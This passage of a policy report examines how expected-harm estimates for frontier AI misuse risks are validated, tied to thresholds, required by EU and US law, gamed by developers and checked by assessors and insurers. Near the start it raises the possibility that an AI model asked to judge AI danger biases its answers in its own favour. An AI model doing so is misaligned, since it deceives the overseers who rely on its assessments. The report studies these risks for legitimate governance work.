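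Simulated experts raise similar doubts. Jackson and colleagues mention promising work in which simulated experts' estimates correlated closely with those of human experts or with known answers. But estimates can correlate closely with the right answers and still all be too high or too low. If a simulated panel always gave a tenth of the correct figure, the correlation would be perfect and the panel would rank attacks in the right order, yet every expected-harm estimate would be ten times too low. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the human and simulated panels differed by about a factor of ten in places. Jackson and colleagues also cite research that found simulated experts inconsistent from one AI model to another and biased towards subjects well represented in their training data.

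Using AI models to judge the danger of AI models also risks circularity. A capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and bias its answers in its own favour. GPT-6 Astra gave the highest of the four forecasts for 2050, which is some evidence against such bias in that case.

### Checks that do not need a catastrophe

The workshop participants did not settle how to validate a risk model. The usual method is to compare predictions with outcomes, as insurers do with flood records, but the catastrophes these models estimate have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. They proposed partial checks instead.

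One is *sensitivity analysis*, in which an assessor changes an input and watches how much the result moves. For Model C, with the other inputs held fixed:

| Input | Low value | High value | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of the capability | 10% | 50% | 230 to 1,700 |
| Test's miss rate | 10% | 60% | 430 to 2,100 |
| Average deaths per epidemic | 0.4 million | 4.5 million | 170 to 1,900 |
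| Number of people who try, relative to the estimate | 0.12 times | 3.6 times | 100 to 3,000 |

The ranges come from earlier sections. The last one, the confidence interval for a rate based on two past cases, changes the result by a factor of 30, while the range for the miss rate changes it by a factor of five. Better information about attackers would therefore narrow the estimate more than another capability test. Workshop participants also suggested checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. A model can pass both checks and still be wrong, because neither reveals a missing scenario.

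Assessors can also test parts of a risk model against experiments. If experts estimate that an AI model doubles novices' success rate at a task, a randomised trial can test this by comparing novices with and without the AI model. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the trial's result with the existing estimate before adding the result to the risk model, because afterwards it is no longer an independent check.

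Building several models with different structures gives another kind of evidence. Weather forecasters and epidemiologists routinely combine models, and participants largely agreed that AI risk would need more than one. Two models might estimate Model C's harm at 200 and 4,000 deaths a year, but both predict that better safeguards would save more lives than a later release. That would be enough to choose between the two measures, but not to show that Model C meets a limit of 500 deaths a year. Agreement is weaker evidence if both models' inputs came from the same few experts.

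All these results go out of date. The participants favoured recording each assumption with its evidence, so that assessors can see which ones a new AI model or a new kind of attack has undermined. They did not agree on how often to update the results, but generally wanted important new evidence to trigger updates, rather than a fixed schedule alone.

### Objections to using numbers at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no basis in evidence. An insurer can count past car crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from established physics, but someone who estimates the chance that AI causes human extinction has no past cases to count and no established theory to calculate from.

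*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the difference is one of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a convincing case for using expert judgement, but it doesn't show that the judgement has to be a single number. Lewis and colleagues took a middle position in 1978, arguing that analysts should say when data are inadequate and, in those cases, give bounds at most.

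Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is weakest for the failure rate of Model C's safeguards, which testers can measure. The estimate of how many people would start an epidemic comes from a handful of cases. Model C's figure of 830 deaths depends on both, so the objection is strongest for that total.

Other critics argue that breaking a risk into steps adds errors that a direct question would avoid. Whether it does depends on how the errors are correlated. If an assessor knows each of ten factors to within a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine, but it can be wrong by a factor of about 1,000 if all ten errors are in the same direction. Workshop participants had the second case in mind when they noted that most current models assume independence, although an AI model that is good at one step of an attack will probably be good at the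 others. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and many of these would need correlations that nobody has measured.

A forecaster who answers a direct question with "1%" may have forgotten a step or counted one twice, and nobody can tell. Estimating each step separately lets critics find the mistake. Researchers could compare the two methods on questions that resolve within a year, such as the number of ransomware attacks on hospitals, with one group estimating the total directly and another estimating the steps. Until someone has run enough of these comparisons, it makes sense to use both methods and investigate any large difference between their estimates.

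The last complaint, which has precedent, is that people trust precise figures more than they should. Lewis and colleagues found that people had misused Rasmussen's study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable, and had sometimes treated its probabilities as firm before understanding how uncertain they were. Some workshop participants feared that very detailed AI models would likewise give a false sense of accuracy.

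Rounding and ranges address this better than leaving out the numbers, because a vague phrase like "cannot rule out" can sound as authoritative as a number. A developer could report that Model C adds "very roughly 1,000 deaths a year, and anywhere from 100 to 3,000 depending on how many people would try". Where the range appears also matters, because the executive summary of Rasmussen's study was overconfident and, according to Lewis and colleagues, by far its most widely read part.

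## Using the estimate in a decision about a model

A developer with an estimate of 830 deaths a year for Model C could base its release decision on the estimate alone, withholding the model as long as the estimate exceeds the limit. It could weigh the estimate alongside other considerations. Or it could use such estimates only in advance, to work out which capabilities should trigger which safeguards, and base the release decision on capability tests.

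In 2024 Koessler and colleagues recommended that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk estimates to help set them. Most other industries compare risk estimates directly with a risk threshold, but Koessler and colleagues thought that AI risk estimates were too unreliable for this and that capability tests were much less uncertain. Under their proposal, a developer first sets a risk threshold and models how capabilities lead to harm. It then sets the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed the risk threshold.

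A risk threshold may be useful even if it never decides a release by itself. A limit on expected deaths can be equally strict for cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas capability thresholds chosen separately may allow far more risk in one area than in the other. Companies mostly choose their capability thresholds by considering whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, but not how likely that is, which can make the thresholds too strict. A limit on risk also leaves developers free to find better or cheaper safeguards, while a rule that prescribes today's safeguards may soon be out of date.

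Koessler and colleagues argue that a regulator can state which harms count, and they suggest concentrating on large single events in which no other company is involved between the developer and the harm. This answers the objection that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its maker cannot foresee or answer for all the effects. They point to courts, which already deal with this problem because merely contributing to a harm is not enough for liability.

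### From a limit to a capability threshold

Model C can show how a developer would place a threshold. With a limit of 500 added deaths a year, the calculation starts from the harm of a ten-point rise in the share of capable students. That rise adds 10,000 deaths a year without safeguards, and 2,000 with safeguards that leave 20% of attackers with useful help. If harm is proportional to the rise, the limits on the rise are:

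without safeguards: 10 points × 500 / 10,000 = 0.5 points

with safeguards: 10 points × 500 / 2,000 = 2.5 points

The developer would have to add the safeguards once a model raises the share by 0.5 points, and find stronger ones or restrict access once it raises the share by 2.5 points. A threshold of 10 points, like the one in Model C's specification, would be much too high for this limit.

Both results still depend on the estimate of how many people would try to cause an epidemic. With the rate in Righetti's appendix, which is 30 times lower, the half-point threshold becomes 15 points. Setting thresholds this way lets people argue about the uncertain inputs once, before a particular model and its release date are at stake. But if they get the threshold wrong, they will repeat the mistake in every later decision that uses it.

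The threshold may also be too low to test. If 1% of students could make the virus without AI, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point rise needs roughly 85 people with the model and 85 without it. Detecting a rise of 2.5 points takes about 550 people in each group, and detecting half a point takes about 7,700. A developer is unlikely to run a laboratory trial with 15,000 people, so it would have to use written tests, which are weaker evidence of what people can do in a laboratory.

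### Whether the advice still holds

Since 2024, researchers have published several detailed estimates, including Righetti's and SaferAI's, but nobody has shown that the results are accurate. Koessler and colleagues' warning against basing a decision on the estimate alone therefore still applies.

The case for relying mainly on capability thresholds has weakened. Developers have found it hard to tell whether their models have crossed some biological thresholds, so capability tests in that area no longer look much more certain than risk estimates. In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached its highest threshold. The threshold then could not help the company choose between internal use, vetted access and public release, because that choice depends on attackers, safeguards and damage, which are the other inputs to an expected-harm estimate. Developers now have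 more reason than they did in 2024 to give these estimates a larger direct role in decisions.

How much a developer should rely on an estimate depends partly on how far it is from the limit. If an assessor believes that an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, and the limit is 500 deaths a year, an estimate below about 17 supports releasing the model and one above 15,000 supports withholding it. Model C's estimate of 830 is between those two figures, so the developer needs other evidence.

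Exceeding a limit can have consequences short of a ban. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the developer might have to notify its board or a regulator, either of which could have a veto, or run more tests with outside evaluators. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that appears too lax if the capability has large benefits or if there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. A company can nearly always find such reasons, so this exception would be safer if the company had to write them down and get someone outside the company to agree.

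### Tiers with a fallback

Caputo and colleagues put the options in a different order in their June 2025 memo. Wherever possible, they would use expected harm to sort models into tiers, perhaps labelled acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. If the error bars on an estimate are too wide, the developer uses scenarios instead. The top tier then corresponds to a harmful scenario happening in full, and lower tiers to parts of it happening. The developer uses capabilities to define the tiers only if scenarios don't work either. Jonas Schuett helped write both this memo and the 2024 paper that made capability thresholds the main basis for decisions.

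The memo treats cybersecurity as the area best suited to numerical estimates. Records of past attacks provide a baseline, and existing reporting systems will pick up many new attacks. Attackers will probably exploit weak systems before strong ones, so small harms should give some warning of large ones. None of this applies to an epidemic, which may be the first sign that anyone has misused a model. Under the memo's approach, a developer might therefore use expected losses in dollars to set a model's cyber tier and scenarios to set its biological tier.

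A developer would classify each model repeatedly, first before training, when it can only forecast the model's capabilities, and last after release. The memo does not specify how wide an estimate's error bar must be before the developer may replace the numerical estimate with scenarios. Without a rule, a developer that dislikes its estimate could call it too uncertain to use. Choosing between numerical estimates and scenarios for each kind of risk before testing would prevent this.

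### What European and American law requires

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice have to estimate both the probability and the severity of each major risk. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, the estimates may be in numbers or words, so a company could comply without giving any numbers. The chapter's examples include a risk score of "moderate" and a table entry that combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high".

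For the risks the Code specifies, companies decide what is acceptable using tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". They may add risk estimates to a tier's definition but don't have to. They must also leave a safety margin that accounts for capabilities their tests missed, safeguards that users get around and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The Code doesn't specify how large this margin should be or set a limit on probability or expected harm.

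The company then faces stricter duties. It may proceed only if it has judged the risks acceptable, and otherwise it must take steps such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Before putting a model on the market, it sends the EU's AI Office a report with its risk estimates and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. In the report, the company must justify its decision and describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. For Model C, one such condition could be a new way around the safeguards that gives useful help to 50% of attackers instead of 20%.

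American state law depends even less on likelihood. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The legal definition of catastrophe includes a number of casualties and an amount of damage, but no probability. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*, developers must send the results of their risk assessments to the state's emergency office every three months, or on another schedule they choose.

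New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition and requires identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. The amended text from the New York State Senate refers to care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is hard to judge without some estimate of that scale, but the section states the legislature's intent and gives no method.

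California can fine a developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million. This gives companies a reason to avoid numbers in their frameworks, because an outsider can check a promise to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 more easily than a promise to keep it "acceptable".

### What the companies state

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) is the most detailed comparison of company frameworks. SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

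The companies did especially badly on defining a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest with 22%, then OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, or described a process for choosing a tolerance. NVIDIA came close to a calculation with a score that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but it did not connect the score to scenarios of harm. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards either, such as a maximum share of forbidden requests that may get through.

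The table shows what the laws and some of the companies state. The entries for OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind describe their 2025 frameworks.

| | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | companies must estimate it, in words or numbers | companies must estimate it, in words or numbers |
| California and New York | no figure | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
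| OpenAI | no acceptable probability | thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| xAI | no acceptable probability | more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Google DeepMind | "heightened risk" | "severe harm", undefined |

None of these contains a limit on expected harm. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold mentions "additional expected harm" but gives no amount. The published figures in deaths or dollars come from outside researchers, such as Righetti and SaferAI.

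SaferAI's grades need some caution because the organisation favours quantified tolerances and took its criteria from a risk management framework that several of its own staff had proposed. A company that deliberately relies on capability thresholds therefore loses marks for doing so. The grades also measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has committed to. But the finding that no company states its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity doesn't depend on how SaferAI weighted its criteria.

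Since then, companies have mostly changed how they argue. Anthropic's risk reports now emphasize the overall level of risk, which brings them closer to using an estimate directly. But when Anthropic and METR agree that a risk is "low", they may not mean the same thing, because the word could mean one in 100 or one in a million. When OpenAI rewrites its framework, it could add an acceptable probability to the severity it already states.

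Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that relying on capability thresholds was still the best practice among leading companies. Some companies stop a release when a model crosses a threshold, while others require stronger safeguards at each successive threshold. Companies often leave out the safety margin that the EU's Code requires. Without a margin, a model that falls just short of a threshold in testing counts as safe, even if the testers probably missed part of its ability.

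### How an estimate can be made to pass

If a developer's estimate has to stay below a limit, small choices about the inputs can lower it as much as a false number would. The table starts with Model C's estimate and changes one input at a time, keeping each earlier change.

| Change | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 830 |
| Prior probability of the capability lowered from 30% to 20% | 500 |
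| Test's miss rate lowered from 20% to 15% | 380 |
| Average deaths per epidemic lowered from 2 million to 1.7 million | 320 |

An expert could defend each of these values. The last is an average that Righetti calculated after excluding epidemics with more than 10 million deaths. Together, the values lower the estimate for Model C from well above a limit of 500 to well below it. An opponent of the release could likewise raise the estimate to about 2,000 by choosing a prior of 40%, a miss rate of 25% and an average of 2.7 million deaths.

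Even honest people can bias an estimate when they adjust its inputs. An assessor whose first result is surprisingly high will look for mistakes that made it too high, and will probably find some. If nobody looks equally hard for mistakes in the other direction, the corrected estimate will be too low. Setting the limit only after seeing the result also biases the decision in the model's favor, because established limits differ enough for a developer to find one that its model meets.

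A company can also leave out scenarios or never add them up. If it assesses six kinds of misuse and expects each to cause 400 deaths a year, each meets a limit of 500, although the total is 2,400. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' frameworks mostly have them judge risks one at a time and often include no criteria for the total. Under established risk management, a company may accept one risk if it has reduced another by at least as much. A developer could use this rule to offset a new biological danger with an improvement in cyber defence, even though different people would bear the two risks.

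A developer can also get a lower estimate by choosing the assessor. Five competent assessors might put a model's harm at 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 deaths a year. A developer that knows their general views can hire the one most likely to say 200 and truthfully call the result an outside estimate. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the company chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results.

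### Outside estimators and open assumptions

Ziosi and colleagues list several proposals that would weaken the link between the assessor and the company: public or pooled funding for audits, a regulator's list of auditors who rotate between companies, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Rotation would help most with the problem of the five assessors, because the developer could no longer choose the one whose estimate is 200. Rotation works only if there are enough qualified assessors, and a few well-resourced organisations currently have most of the necessary skill and computing power.

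Independent assessors also need good access to the model, because those who can only send requests to a finished product will tend to miss dangerous abilities. Signatories to the EU's Code have to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a released model, and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they may delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days only in rare cases, such as when publication would itself increase the risk. These protections are strong, but they cover tests of the model, not estimates of how many people would misuse it.

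Publishing the inputs would let readers quickly repeat the calculation with their own values, such as a different prior for Model C. However, a complete list of the steps in a biological attack might help an attacker, and companies already withhold much of their evidence for commercial and security reasons. A reasonable compromise is to publish the numbers and their sources, and give the details of sensitive steps only to a regulator. The regulator may then have to make its own estimate, as Koessler and colleagues expect, because checking a company's multiplication is not enough to judge whether its figure is reasonable.

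A record of changes would make tuning visible. The EU's Code requires a changelog for a company's framework, including the reasons for each update. A similar changelog for estimates would show, for example, that a company lowered the prior from 30% to 20% two weeks before release, and would let the company explain why.

Comparing estimates with later incident reports can show whether an assessor tends to underestimate harm. If an assessor's last five estimates of cyber losses averaged a third of the losses that followed, a regulator could require a safety margin of at least a factor of three on the next estimate. This would turn the Code's instruction to consider past accuracy into a numerical requirement. Public databases of AI incidents are not yet good enough for this, because reporting is voluntary and the databases are incompatible.

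### Estimating losses as insurers do

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate risk accurately because they lose money when they underestimate it. Gabriel Weil argues in the magazine *AI Frontiers* that letting developers pick their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest, and that compulsory liability insurance would make insurers risk their own capital on the assessment. There are signs that this can work for smaller harms. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers often test AI systems in simulations before offering cover, which amounts to an audit.

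The largest harms could far exceed insurance coverage. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, while specialist insurers think the biggest developers' liabilities could reach tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. An insurer that can lose at most $50 million has no financial reason to find out whether a catastrophe would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

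Insurers may also not know how much AI risk they already carry. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's finding that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure comes from ordinary policies that do not mention AI. The underwriting company estimates that an AI catastrophe would cause about $100 billion in direct damage. It sells AI insurance, and some people in the industry regard such warnings as marketing. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could build up across several kinds of insurance at once, which would make the total hard to see from any one policy.

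Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the US government organise the estimates. For years it has required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. Because a government can give every insurer the same scenario, the spread of their estimates shows how uncertain the figure is. For example, ten insurers might put the damage from one computer worm at between $20 billion and $200 billion. Developers also would not choose who makes the estimates.

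An exercise of this kind estimates only the damage a given attack would do. Someone still has to estimate how likely the attack is and how much a particular model adds to that likelihood. Insurers also know most about insured losses, but an epidemic would kill many people who have no policy. The government could ask public health experts about deaths and intelligence agencies about attackers, because these groups have knowledge that insurers and developers lack.

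### A reviewer's checklist

Someone who receives an expected-harm estimate for a model can start with these questions:

1. Which model, release condition, kind of harm, period and baseline does the figure cover?
2. Who set the limit, and does a dated document show that they did so before anyone calculated the estimate?
3. Who chose and paid the assessors, and can they publish without the developer's consent?
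4. Does the estimate give the probability of the capability separately from the harm if the model has it?
5. Is the main figure a mean, and how much of it comes from the largest events?
6. Which scenarios did the assessors leave out, what rough figure would they give them, and have they added up the rest?
7. Did anyone outside the company measure how often attackers get past the safeguards, and does the calculation count the safeguards only once?
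8. Which inputs changed between the first draft and the final version, and would the model still pass with the original values?
9. What is the smallest plausible change in the inputs that would reverse the decision?
10. What event after release would make the developer restrict or withdraw the model, and who is watching for it?
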